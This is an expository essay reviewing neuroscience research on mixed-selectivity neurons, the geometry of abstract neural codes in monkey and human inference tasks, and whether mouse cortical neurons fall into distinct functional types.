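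One study cited by Fusi and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. A moderate dose of amphetamine made the high-dimensional parts of prefrontal activity more distinct, and a higher dose made them less distinct. But amphetamine has many other effects on the brain, so the study can't isolate the contribution of mixed selectivity.

The mouse study *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* used light to switch off areas of cortex while mice combined a remembered cue with a visible one to choose left or right. The mice did worse, especially at the point where they had to combine the two cues. The same areas contained neurons that fired for only one combination of cues, like the third neuron in the picture example. But switching off an area silences its pure neurons too. A decisive experiment would silence only the mixed neurons and test whether the animal can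 still respond to each cue separately but not to the combination.

### What mixing costs

Mixed-selectivity neurons make it easier to tell apart not only similar situations but also noisy versions of the same situation, which should be treated alike. In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this in a model where neurons receive random connections from two sources of information and fire if their total input passes a threshold.

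A simplified calculation shows the problem. Let the correlation between two patterns of activity be 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Two glimpses of the same red circle might produce input patterns with a correlation of 0.9, because of noise. A red circle and a red square share one of their two properties, so their correlation might be 0.5. If the total inputs follow a bell curve and each mixed neuron fires for half of all inputs, the correlation between the patterns of mixed neurons is

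output correlation = (2/π) × arcsin(input correlation)

The right-hand column gives the corresponding values for a higher threshold, where each neuron fires for only a tenth of all inputs.

| Compared inputs | Input correlation | Output, neurons fire for half | Output, neurons fire for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two glimpses of a red circle | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Red circle and red square | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

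The mixed neurons make the neural responses to the circle and the square less alike, which helps a decoder distinguish them. But they also make the responses to the two glimpses of the circle less alike, so a decoder fitted to one glimpse is more likely to fail on the other. Both effects are stronger when the neurons are more selective.

Barak and colleagues found that the best compromise depends on the task, but in all the realistic cases they analysed, it required each neuron to respond to about 10% of inputs. This is far less selective than Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 0.2% to 1% for the medial temporal lobe. The prefrontal cortex may be less selective still, since Tye and colleagues say that 30% to 40% of its neurons respond to a cue that predicts something important. These figures come from different measures and thresholds, so the comparison is only rough.

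*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that the best level of selectivity also depends on how smooth the task is. Selective neurons are better for sorting inputs into arbitrary categories, while more broadly responsive neurons are better for controlling movement, because a small change in limb position should change the command only slightly.

Mixing can also make it harder for an animal to apply what it has learned to a new situation. Suppose a population had four neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A downstream neuron could learn any of the 16 splits of these combinations, but if it learned to respond to red from squares alone, the response would not extend to red circles. With input from a pure colour neuron, it would respond to red circles too. Applying learning across conditions in this way is called cross-condition generalisation, and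 a code that mixed everything at random would do it badly.

The brain also has too few neurons to mix everything. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and a population can't have more dimensions than neurons. Tye and colleagues argue that the brain avoids this problem by mixing only the variables that matter for the current task. If two tasks depend on ten variables each, with none in common, mixing each set separately takes 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons. Brain rhythms or chemicals such as dopamine could select the relevant inputs, though this part of their proposal is more speculative. The proposal also suggests that a result like the one from 2013 may not hold for the brain at large, because a population can reach the maximum number of dimensions in a task with three variables but fall far short of it for everything a monkey deals with in a day.

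### Useful or merely unavoidable

Mixing would be useful for flexibility, but we would also expect it in a network that nobody had designed to mix. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* tested a simulated network of 1,000 randomly connected neurons. In 99.9% of them, the response to a choice depended on the phase of the task. Tye and colleagues themselves write that mixed selectivity is almost unavoidable in artificial networks. Finding many mixed neurons in the cortex is therefore weak evidence that the brain needs them.

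Johnston and colleagues offer a different reason why mixed neurons might be useful. In their calculations, mixed neurons led to far fewer decoding errors than pure ones for the same number of spikes, and this advantage didn't depend on a linear decoder. If so, the brain should mix variables even when no decision requires the combination. They tested this in monkeys that had to remember the category of a moving pattern, using parietal neurons that also carried information about a second, unrelated feature. The neurons did mix the category with that feature. But accidental mixing would produce the same result, so the finding fits their theory without favouring it over that explanation.

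A stronger test is to track how mixing changes as an animal learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) followed monkeys learning a rule in which the correct response depended on the combination of colour and shape, so pure neurons alone could not solve the task. The researchers first worked out what two kinds of neural population would look like. A population whose neurons respond to random nonlinear mixtures would have a high-dimensional code that separates every condition but generalises poorly. If the neurons responded only to what the task requires, the code would be low-dimensional and generalise well.

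Early in learning, the recorded neurons seemed to have randomly mixed selectivity, and later they became selective for the rule. The later code also helped the monkeys apply the rule to a new set of pictures. Random mixing might therefore be a good starting point for an animal that doesn't yet know what matters, which it gives up once it has learned.

The 2013 result seems to conflict with this, since those monkeys were well trained and their neurons still reached high dimensionality. The difference may lie in the tasks, because a monkey that has learned a rule about colour and shape only needs to track whether the picture calls for a response, while one that has to reproduce any of 12 sequences has to keep them distinct. Dang and colleagues also found that nonlinear mixing in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons grew stronger over a session as the animals learned that session's statistics, so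 learning doesn't seem to change mixing in the same direction in every task.

### What an observer can read

Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself". This is too strong for some mixed neurons. If a neuron fires only for red circles, an observer can infer from a burst that the monkey is looking at one. The claim is more convincing for a neuron with intermediate responses to many of the 24 conditions, because several conditions could produce the same firing rate. The neurons that became selective for the rule in the 2026 study are easier to interpret, because an observer who knew the rule could label them with it.

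High dimensionality alone does not make neurons hard to read. A population of 24 neurons, each firing in a different condition, would have the maximum dimensionality, and an observer could label every neuron in it. The need for flexibility explains why neurons should mix nonlinearly and differ from each other, but not why their mixtures should be so hard to describe. Noise may be part of the reason, since very selective neurons exaggerate small differences between inputs.

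Neurons can also be hard to read when dimensionality is low. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of artificial networks, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that units can respond to several unrelated features merely because the directions for those features don't line up with the units. The tilted square is a small example of this.

Decoders do much better, but high dimensionality makes their success less informative. If a population really has 24 dimensions for 24 conditions, a linear decoder can separate recall from recognition, but it can also separate any 12 conditions from the other 12. Decoding the type of test therefore shows that the neurons distinguish the conditions, but is not evidence that they represent the type of test as a variable in its own right. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that the type of test is easier to decode than arbitrary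 splits, or that a decoder fitted with some objects works for others.

Analyses that try to discover the variables without labels are affected most. In the earlier example, the four clumps sat at the corners of a square, which revealed the two variables. If the clumps were all equally far apart, as in a regular tetrahedron, the plot wouldn't suggest which ones belong together, and the same is true of 24 equally spaced clumps in 24 dimensions. Real prefrontal populations aren't this uniform, because many of their neurons also respond to single variables or sums of them, which pulls related conditions closer together. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues say in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that it remains unclear how best to design experiments and analyse data to characterise mixed selectivity. An analyst without labels would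 most likely find the simple variables and miss the nonlinear mixtures, which were the part of the code that weakened when the monkeys made mistakes.

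## Codes that are mixed yet generalise: inference tasks in monkeys and humans

A population of mixed neurons can be orderly even if nobody can label any of its neurons. The order lies in how its responses to different conditions are arranged relative to each other, which researchers call the geometry of the code. They look for it mainly by testing cross-condition generalisation, which is whether a decoder still works in conditions it was not fitted on. Some populations fail this test even though every neuron in them has an obvious label.

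### A square and four dedicated neurons

The two linear mixed neurons from earlier respond to red and green circles and squares. Both start from 5 spikes per second and add 10 for red. The first also adds 10 for a circle, and the second adds 10 for a square. Neither is easy to label, but when each neuron's firing rate is plotted on its own axis, the four pictures form the corners of a tilted square.

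Suppose we fit a colour decoder using only the circles. Both neurons fire 10 more spikes per second for the red circle than for the green one, so the decoder adds their rates with equal weight. The sum is 40 for the red circle and 20 for the green one, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 30. The sum is also 40 for the red square and 20 for the green one, so the decoder gets the squares' colours right without having been fitted on them.

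If four dedicated neurons replace these, each firing at 15 for one picture and at 5 for the other three, an observer could label them "red circle", "green circle" and so on. A colour decoder fitted on the circles subtracts the green-circle neuron's rate from the red-circle neuron's, which gives 10 for red and −10 for green. It doesn't use the other two neurons, because they fire at 5 for both circles. When the picture is a square, the red-circle and green-circle neurons both fire at 5, so the result is 0 for either colour and the decoder performs at chance.

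Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used three measures that separate these cases.

- *Cross-condition generalisation performance* is the decoder's accuracy in the conditions left out of the fitting, averaged over the different ways of leaving conditions out. If it is clearly higher than for responses placed at random, Bernardi and colleagues say that the population represents the variable in an abstract format.
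- The *parallelism score* compares directions. Going from green to red changes the population's activity in some direction for circles and in some direction for squares. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. With more than two such directions, it is the average over all pairs of them.
- *Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Four pictures allow three such splits: by colour, by shape, and by diagonal, which puts the red circle with the green square.

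| | Two mixed neurons (square) | Four dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Can an observer label each neuron? | No | Yes |
| Colour decoder fitted on one shape, tested on the other | 100% | 50% |
| Parallelism score for colour | 1 | 0 |
| Shattering dimensionality | At most 92% | 100% |

The 92% comes from the diagonal split, where a linear decoder can classify at most three of the four pictures correctly.

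Whether a code is abstract therefore depends on whether its neurons are selective for a single variable or for a combination of variables. The picture and question neurons that Bausch and colleagues found are mostly selective for a single variable, which is why their picture decoder worked equally well under every question.

Concept cells are harder to classify. A cell for Jennifer Aniston generalises across photographs of her, but if a population contained only cells dedicated to one person each, a decoder for "actress" trained on some actresses would fail on the rest. Yet Reber and colleagues could use the activity of real medial temporal lobe populations to decode the categories of images left out of training. This category information must come from cells that respond to several related things or from weak activity in other cells.

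A code can also have most of the advantages of both arrangements. For example, we could add to the two mixed neurons a third that fires at 9 spikes per second for the red circle and 5 for everything else. The colour decoder would still work on the shape it was not fitted on, and the parallelism score would fall only to 0.96. The four points would no longer lie on a plane, so a linear decoder could also make the diagonal split. The two diagonal groups would be only about 2 spikes per second apart, compared with 14 for the two colours, so the diagonal split would fail first if the neurons were noisy.

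### A rule that monkeys had to infer

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this kind of geometry in two monkeys that had learned a task with a hidden context. On each trial, the monkey held down a button while one of four abstract pictures appeared, and then had to release the button or keep holding it. For two of the pictures, the correct response earned a drink. For the other two it only avoided a time-out and having to repeat the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning. The correct response then reversed for all four pictures, and two of them also changed whether they earned a drink. Rules with this structure look like this:

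| Picture | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Release, drink | Hold, drink |
| B | Release, no drink | Hold, no drink |
| C | Hold, drink | Release, no drink |
| D | Hold, no drink | Release, drink |

The monkeys usually got the first picture after a switch wrong, but they did better than chance on the remaining pictures the first time each one appeared in the new context. They had inferred from one or more changed rules that the others had changed too, rather than relearning each picture separately.

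This inference does not prove that the monkeys' neurons represented the context itself. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a large enough look-up table of trial sequences would produce the same behaviour. They therefore recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex on its inner side. They first analysed the 900 milliseconds before the neurons could respond to a new picture, when any information about the task had to come from earlier trials.

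The two contexts and four pictures give eight conditions, which also differ in the correct action and in whether there was a drink (the "value"). To measure how well context generalised, the team

1. divided the eight conditions into the four from context 1 and the four from context 2;
2. set aside one condition from each group and fitted a linear decoder on the other six;
3. tested the decoder on the two conditions set aside;
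4. repeated this for all 4 × 4 = 16 ways of choosing those two conditions, and averaged the results.

An ordinary decoding test holds out some trials from each of the eight conditions, so the decoder has been trained on other trials from every condition in the test.

Before the picture appeared, all three areas represented context and value in an abstract format. The two prefrontal areas also represented action this way, but the hippocampus did not, although an ordinary decoder could extract action there. Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare, and the generalisation did not depend especially on them. An observer examining the neurons one at a time would have seen no clear pattern, but a weighted sum of their firing rates gave the context even in conditions not used to choose the weights.

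The result for context is more surprising than the other two. All the rewarded conditions involved a drink, and all the "release" conditions involved the same movement, so it is easy to see why neurons might respond alike within each group. The trials of context 1 had nothing in common except that they tended to follow one another.

That raises a possible problem, because neurons whose activity drifts slowly will also fire similarly on neighbouring trials. But the context switched many times during a session, so the drift would have had to reverse with each switch. Drift also makes it hard to explain why, after the picture appeared, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time while cross-condition generalisation fell to chance. Drift should affect all the conditions in a block in much the same way, so it should have helped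 both decoders.

The fall more likely happened because the monkey had to combine the context with the picture to choose a response, and nonlinear mixing of the two broke up the parallel arrangement, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest. They did not have enough data to examine the brief moment of decision on its own. The hippocampus kept context in a more abstract format during this period.

With eight conditions and three variables, a population with only pure or linear mixed neurons would place its responses at the corners of a box. The team simulated 100 such populations for each area, choosing the sides of the box to match the generalisation they had measured. Before the picture appeared, the real populations had a shattering dimensionality of 70% in the hippocampus, 75% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 74% in the anterior cingulate, each higher than in any of the matching simulations.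 After the picture appeared, it rose to 88% or 89%. The real neurons must therefore have distorted the box, as the third neuron distorted the square, which gave them some of the high dimensionality seen in earlier prefrontal recordings.

### Errors and the geometry of context

If the monkeys relied on this geometry, it should weaken when they make mistakes. Cross-condition generalisation for context was lower before errors, by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus, 6.9 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 6.5 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding of context did not fall significantly. Bernardi and colleagues take this as evidence that performance depends on the format of the information as well as its presence.

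The numbers support only part of that. Ordinary decoding also fell in all three areas, by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points. In the two prefrontal areas, it fell nearly as much as generalisation did. These drops were not statistically significant because the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for generalisation. The neurons may therefore have carried less information about context of any kind before an error, perhaps because the monkey was not paying attention. A stronger test would compare the two drops directly, or change the geometry and see whether the monkey makes the expected errors.

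### Patients who worked out the rule

The monkeys had practised extensively before the recordings, so Bernardi and colleagues could not tell whether the geometry appeared when the monkeys first understood the task or developed over months of training. Courellis and colleagues addressed this by studying epilepsy patients, who can learn such a task in one session, and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's account of the study, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons in 17 patients. The six recorded areas included the hippocampus, the amygdala, the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe.

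Each picture had a correct response, left or right, and a reward of 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a hidden context that switched without a cue. As with the monkeys, the important trials were those just after a switch, when patients could respond correctly only by inference.

In sessions where patients could make the inference, hippocampal neurons represented the context, and decoders for both context and picture generalised across conditions. The researchers did not find this in sessions without successful inference or in the other five areas. The firing and tuning of hippocampal neurons also changed considerably as patients learned.

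Patients developed this geometry both in sessions where they learned the rules by trial and error and in sessions where researchers explained the rules. An explanation takes a few minutes, so the geometry does not require long training. It is also less likely to come from a particular history of rewards and mistakes. But the comparison between sessions with and without inference is correlational. Patients who are tired or distracted may fail to infer the rule and also have less orderly hippocampal activity, without one causing the other.

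The restriction to the hippocampus conflicts with the monkey results, where context was also abstract in the prefrontal areas. The human recordings averaged about 500 neurons per area, similar to the monkey study, so a shortage of neurons is not an obvious explanation. However, the researchers had to divide those neurons between sessions with and without inference, which makes a weak effect easier to miss. The frontal electrodes were in the medial frontal cortex, so the study does not show what the human dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does. Training could also matter, because a rule might start out in the hippocampus and spread to the prefrontal cortex over months of practice. Testing this would require recording from both areas throughout that time.

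### Two kinds of yes

The human medial frontal cortex carries variables that generalise, but which ones depends on the task. In *Flexible recruitment of memory-based choice representations by the human medial frontal cortex*, Minxha, Adolphs and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,430 neurons in 13 patients, 767 in the medial frontal cortex and 663 in the hippocampus and amygdala. In each session, patients saw 320 pictures of human faces, monkey faces, fruit and cars. In some blocks they said whether a picture belonged to a certain category, such as fruit, and in others whether they had seen it before. They answered yes or no with a button press or an eye movement.

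The team fitted decoders in one task and tested them in the other. The table also gives the accuracy of ordinary decoding, averaged over both tasks.

| Variable (chance) | Test | Hippocampus and amygdala | Medial frontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture category (25%) | Ordinary decoding | 98% | 49% |
| Picture category (25%) | Across tasks | 98% | 41% |
| Seen before or new (50%) | Ordinary decoding | 69% | 76% |
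| Seen before or new (50%) | Across tasks | 67% | 55% |

In the hippocampus and amygdala, a decoder lost almost no accuracy when the task changed. This was probably due mostly to the amygdala, which contained 229 of the 264 neurons selective for picture category. A decoder could also tell old pictures from new ones using activity in the amygdala, but not in the hippocampus. Familiarity was at least as easy to decode from the medial frontal cortex, but the way neurons there encoded it changed with the task.

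The patient's answer was easiest to decode from the medial frontal cortex, with 89% accuracy. A decoder for "yes" fitted on button presses also worked on eye movements, so it was not just detecting a movement. It also worked when the question changed from fruit to cars. But a decoder fitted on "yes, this is a fruit" did no better than chance on "yes, I have seen this before". The region seems to use one direction of activity for decisions about categories and another for decisions about memory.

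Many of the neurons involved were fairly specialised. Of the 767 medial frontal neurons, 101 distinguished yes from no in the memory task and 82 did so in the category task. Neurons important to the decoder in one task tended to be less important in the other. This is close to the example with four dedicated neurons. An observer could correctly label one of these neurons "yes, I remember this", but it would be little help in working out whether the patient thinks a picture shows a fruit.

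### Chasing prey on a screen

Even when a code is orderly, the same decoder may not work everywhere. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint from the group that recorded hippocampal neurons during spoken stories. In this study, 21 patients played a video game in which they used a joystick to move a circle around a screen and catch one of two fleeing squares. The team recorded 726 hippocampal neurons and estimated how each neuron's firing depended on the positions of the circle and the two squares.

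About 30% of the neurons tracked the patient's own circle, 26% the square that the patient went on to catch, and 19% the other square. The neurons did not divide into separate groups for the three shapes. More than a fifth of all neurons tracked at least two of them, usually with a different map for each. A burst from one neuron could therefore mean that the patient's circle was at the top left or that a square was at the bottom right.

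The maps were easier to separate across the population. The ten directions of activity that best described the maps for the patient's own position accounted for 71% of the variation in those maps, but only 12% in the maps for the chosen square. Most of the information about the two positions therefore lay in different directions, so a later stage of the brain could read one position without much interference from the other.

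The team then fitted a decoder to tell whether the patient's own circle was on the left or right of the screen, and applied it to activity related to the squares. It was 73% accurate for the chosen square and 32% accurate for the unchosen one. A decoder fitted on the chosen square was 26% accurate for the unchosen square. Guessing would give 50%, so both decoders were wrong about the unchosen square more often than guessing would be, and reversing their answers for that square would make them 68% and 74% accurate.

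Chericoni and colleagues count the reversed results as generalisation because the maps are still systematically related, which is reasonable as a description of the geometry. But a downstream neuron with fixed weights would put the other square on the wrong side most of the time. It could use the relation only if it also received a signal about which square the activity referred to. By Bernardi and colleagues' definition, a decoder that does worse than chance has failed to generalise.

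The game itself may also produce some of this pattern. Patients steer towards the square they are chasing, so their circle will often be on the same side of the screen as that square, while the other square may often be on the opposite side. A decoder could therefore do better than chance for one square and worse than chance for the other even if the neurons tracked only the patient's own position. The team's model estimates a separate effect for each position, which should reduce this problem, but such effects are hard to separate when the positions change together. A version of the game in which the squares moved independently of the patient would make them easier to separate.

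### Who chooses the variables?

One objection to all these studies is that the experimenter chooses which variables to test. Bernardi and colleagues designed a task around context, value and action, and then found all three in the neurons' activity. Another experimenter might have designed a task around other variables and found those instead. If so, cross-condition generalisation would be no better than ordinary decoding at showing which variables the brain itself uses.

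Bernardi and colleagues partly answered this by testing all 35 ways of dividing the eight conditions into two groups of four, most of which have no name. Ordinary decoders could make nearly all of these splits, so success at decoding context was not informative. Very few splits generalised across conditions. Before the picture appeared, context and value generalised best in all three areas, as did action in the two prefrontal areas. An analyst who knew only that there were eight numbered kinds of trial could have run the same analysis and found that these groupings stood out.

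The researchers also tested the method on an artificial network, where they knew which variables had been learned. They trained it to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, a linear decoder could separate the digits almost perfectly for any of the 35 ways of dividing them into two equal groups, but only the two divisions that the network had learned to report generalised significantly. A second network, trained by reward on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, often developed an abstract representation of context, although context was not explicit in its input or output. The method can therefore find variables that a system has learned, at least in simple cases.

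The measure can also show that an experimenter has chosen the wrong variable. In Minxha and colleagues' experiment, the decoder for yes versus no did not generalise from one task to the other, which showed that "yes" covers at least two things in the medial frontal cortex. An ordinary decoder fitted within each task would have supported treating yes and no as a single variable.

These replies do not fully answer the objection, because someone still has to define the eight conditions. If the neurons also represented the monkey's thirst or the number of trials since the last switch, no way of grouping the eight conditions would reveal it. The 35 splits also leave out 92 unequal ones, such as one condition against the other seven, and any variable with more than two values. Testing every split soon becomes impractical as conditions are added, since there are 6,435 equal splits with 16 conditions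 and about 1.35 million with 24. The experimenter would also need enough trials of each condition to fit and test the decoders.

Bernardi and colleagues describe, but did not carry out, a way to check the result without relying on the experimenter's choice of variables. Suppose a monkey already knows the task, and the experimenter introduces a new cue for each context but shows it with only three of the context's four conditions. If the neurons group those four conditions together, the monkey should expect the cue with the fourth condition the first time it appears. If the experimenter repeated this with groupings that do not generalise in the neurons, the monkey should fail to make the connection. The test would require many new situations within a single recording session, but it would show whether the groupings in the neurons are the ones the animal uses.

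## Whether cortical neurons fall into distinct types

Two populations of neurons can have the same response geometry and still differ in how easy they are to label. Suppose half the neurons in one population fire more for red and the other half for circles. The population's responses to the four combinations of colour and shape then form a square. A second population, in which every neuron adds up colour and shape with its own random weights, can form much the same square. An observer could sort a thousand neurons from the first population into two types and label the types, but would need a thousand descriptions for the second.

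Neuroscientists call the first kind of code categorical and the second non-categorical or category-free. They disagree strongly about which one the cortex uses. Lorenzo Posani helped organise a packed session on the question in 2023, and he recalls in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that its vehemence surprised him.

### Neighbours that are closer than chance

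To look for types, researchers describe each neuron by its response profile, a list of numbers for how much each task variable changes its firing. With two variables, each neuron can be plotted as a point on a graph, and types would appear as separate clumps. With eight variables, researchers can't check for clumps by eye, so they need a statistical test.

*A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) introduces a test of whether neurons fall into distinct types, applied to the parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions about sights and sounds. The test treats each neuron's response profile as an arrow from the origin, whose direction shows the neuron's mixture of variables. It measures the angle between each arrow and its nearest neighbours, then compares the typical angle with what random mixing would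 produce.

In the simplest version of random mixing, a neuron is equally likely to point in any direction. If 36 neurons point in random directions on a sheet of paper, each is on average 5 degrees from its nearest neighbour. If the same 36 neurons formed four types of nine, with each type spread over 10 degrees, the average would be about 0.6 degrees. The rat neurons were no closer to their neighbours than expected from random mixing, which is why the paper calls them category-free.

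This comparison can mislead if one variable dominates, for example if a rat's movements affect most neurons far more than anything else does. The arrows will then crowd around the movement axis, and neighbours will be closer than they would be if the arrows pointed in random directions, even though the neurons form a single stretched cloud with no gaps. A fairer comparison uses simulated neurons drawn from a cloud with the same stretch. Statisticians call this simulated population a null model because it shows what the data would look like if the neurons had no distinct types.

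Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) used a null model of this kind in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, and did find types. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to evaluate outcomes, while rats made decisions that varied in difficulty and reward. The neurons fell into clusters, each matching one decision variable, such as the rat's confidence in its choice. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, mainly carried a single variable. This link to the striatum is evidence, independent of the clustering algorithm, that these neurons form a type.

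Other work on the orbitofrontal cortex points to the same conclusion. Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, describe groups of neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, grouped neurons twice, once from their responses alone and once by the variables they might encode, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Unlike a nearest-neighbour test, this comparison checks whether the groups correspond to variables that somebody can name.

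### A survey of the mouse cortex

These studies used different animals, regions and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same test across the cortex. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trains mice on a standard task. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. For a block of trials, the stimulus appears on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse can learn which side to expect.

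The dataset has 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. For each neuron, the team fitted a model that predicts its firing from eight variables: the block, the stimulus's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the mouse's wheel movements, whisking and licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. After dropping neurons that these variables barely affected, the team tested each region like this:

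1. Divide the neurons into groups with *k*-means, an algorithm that makes each group as compact as it can. Try every number of groups from 3 to 20.
2. Score each division, and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Simulate the same number of neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centre and stretch as the real one, and put them through steps 1 and 2. Do this 100 times.
4. Count how many standard deviations the real score lies above the average simulated score.

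The score in step 2 is the silhouette score. For each neuron, let *a* be its average distance to the other neurons in its group and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Then

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

and the score for the region is the average over its neurons. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. But a high score alone does not show that there are groups. If neurons lie evenly along a line, with no gaps at all, and we cut the line in half, the two halves score about 0.63. The simulated neurons are there to show how high a score the algorithm can get by cutting up a cloud that has no types in it.

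Only three regions passed the test for clusters after the team corrected for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the forelimb area of the primary somatosensory cortex. The test required at least 50 suitable neurons, which seems to have left about 20 of the 43 regions. Five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex failed, including the whisker area, so clusters are not a general feature of primary sensory areas.

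Clustering weakened from sensory to higher areas. Posani and colleagues ranked the regions using a published hierarchy based on the connections between them, and found a correlation of −0.63 between a region's rank and the strength of its clustering. The correlation was −0.62 when they repeated the analysis with average firing rates in 16 conditions, which don't depend on the fitted model. They suggest that the primary areas get their clusters from separate streams of input, which later areas mix.

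Only one of the five clusters in the visual cortex had much to do with the picture on the screen. It combined the stimulus's side and contrast with the mouse's choice. Two of the others depended mainly on the block and two on how much the mouse was whisking, so an observer could label each of those four in a word or two.

The team also found clusters when it pooled neurons from regions that had none individually. The pooled somatomotor regions scored about 7 standard deviations above the simulated neurons, and a group of regions near the midline scored about 5. The pooled prefrontal regions still showed no clusters. Part of the increase may come from the larger samples, because the same degree of clustering is easier to detect with more neurons. But real differences between regions must also contribute, because regions with stronger anatomical connections had more similar average profiles.

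The final version appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026. Its title is now *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. The numbers here are from the 2024 preprint, but the main conclusion has not changed. The researchers could also work out with surprising accuracy which part of the cortex a neuron came from based on its responses, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where regions differ clearly but each contains a mix of opinions.

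The "jacks-of-all-trades" in that headline overstates the result of the clustering test, which does not classify single neurons as specialists or generalists. A region without clusters can still contain neurons that respond to one variable, at the edges of a continuous cloud. Mixed neurons can also form clusters if many share the same mixture, as in the fifth visual cluster.

### How types limit dimensionality

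If all the neurons of one type respond identically, they act like a single large neuron. A population with five such types therefore has at most five dimensions, however many cells it contains. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the types are looser. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation between conditions along one direction of the population's activity. The ratio is 4 if four directions share the variation equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. For *k* types placed at random and *M* conditions, they found that the highest possible value is about

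*M* × *k*(1 + σ²)² / (1 + *M* + *k*(1 + σ²)²)

where σ measures how much neurons of the same type differ from each other. With 16 conditions and five types of identical neurons, σ is 0 and the limit is 3.6. If σ is 1, it rises to 8.6. Variety within types can therefore provide much of the dimensionality that strict types would rule out.

In the recordings, the participation ratio was higher in regions with weaker clustering, and it rose from sensory to higher areas. The number of conditions a decoder could distinguish also rose, from 5 in one somatosensory region to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

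Shattering dimensionality, the share of splits of the conditions into two equal groups that a linear decoder could make, was at least 90% in nearly every region. This is less striking than it sounds, because the team first merged any conditions that the decoder confused, and then counted a split as a success at about two-thirds accuracy, where chance is half. "Highly separable" in the new title describes the result better than the earlier "always high-dimensional", because the participation ratio, another measure of dimensionality, was low in some sensory areas.

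### Why the studies disagree

The survey barely tested the orbitofrontal cortex, where Hirokawa and colleagues found types, because only the ventrolateral area seems to have had enough neurons. The results conflict more directly in the motor cortex. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) recorded 20,000 neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice that made decisions based on touch. They found distinct populations for the stimulus, the choice and the action, with response profiles that recurred from mouse to mouse. That area is part of the secondary motor cortex, where Posani and colleagues found no significant clusters. Yang and colleagues had more neurons from this area than the survey had from the whole cortex, so they could have detected types that a smaller sample would miss.

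The choice of variables can also hide types. Suppose some neurons encode how confident an animal is and others encode how much reward it expects. If every correct choice earns the same drink, confidence and expected reward rise and fall together, so the two types look like one. To distinguish them, the experimenter must also vary the size of the reward, as Hirokawa and colleagues did. The eight variables in the mouse survey include neither confidence nor expected reward, so the survey could not have separated neurons that differed only in those respects. Adding variables can also split a type, since neurons that encode eight variables in the same way may encode a ninth differently.

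Posani and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that the task was simple. The mice had practised a single task, often for longer than they needed to learn it. The researchers note that in simulated networks, only complex tasks require separate groups of neurons. The neurons of a mouse that had to switch between several tasks might form more clusters.

A null model that ignores the stretch of the cloud makes it too easy to find types. A bell-shaped cloud with the right stretch is better, but real neurons can differ from it for reasons other than falling into types. For example, a region might have many weakly responsive neurons and a few very responsive ones. A significant result therefore shows only that the neurons do not resemble one particular kind of random population, and researchers still have to check for gaps between the supposed types. Even in the three regions that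 passed, the clusters were not well separated.

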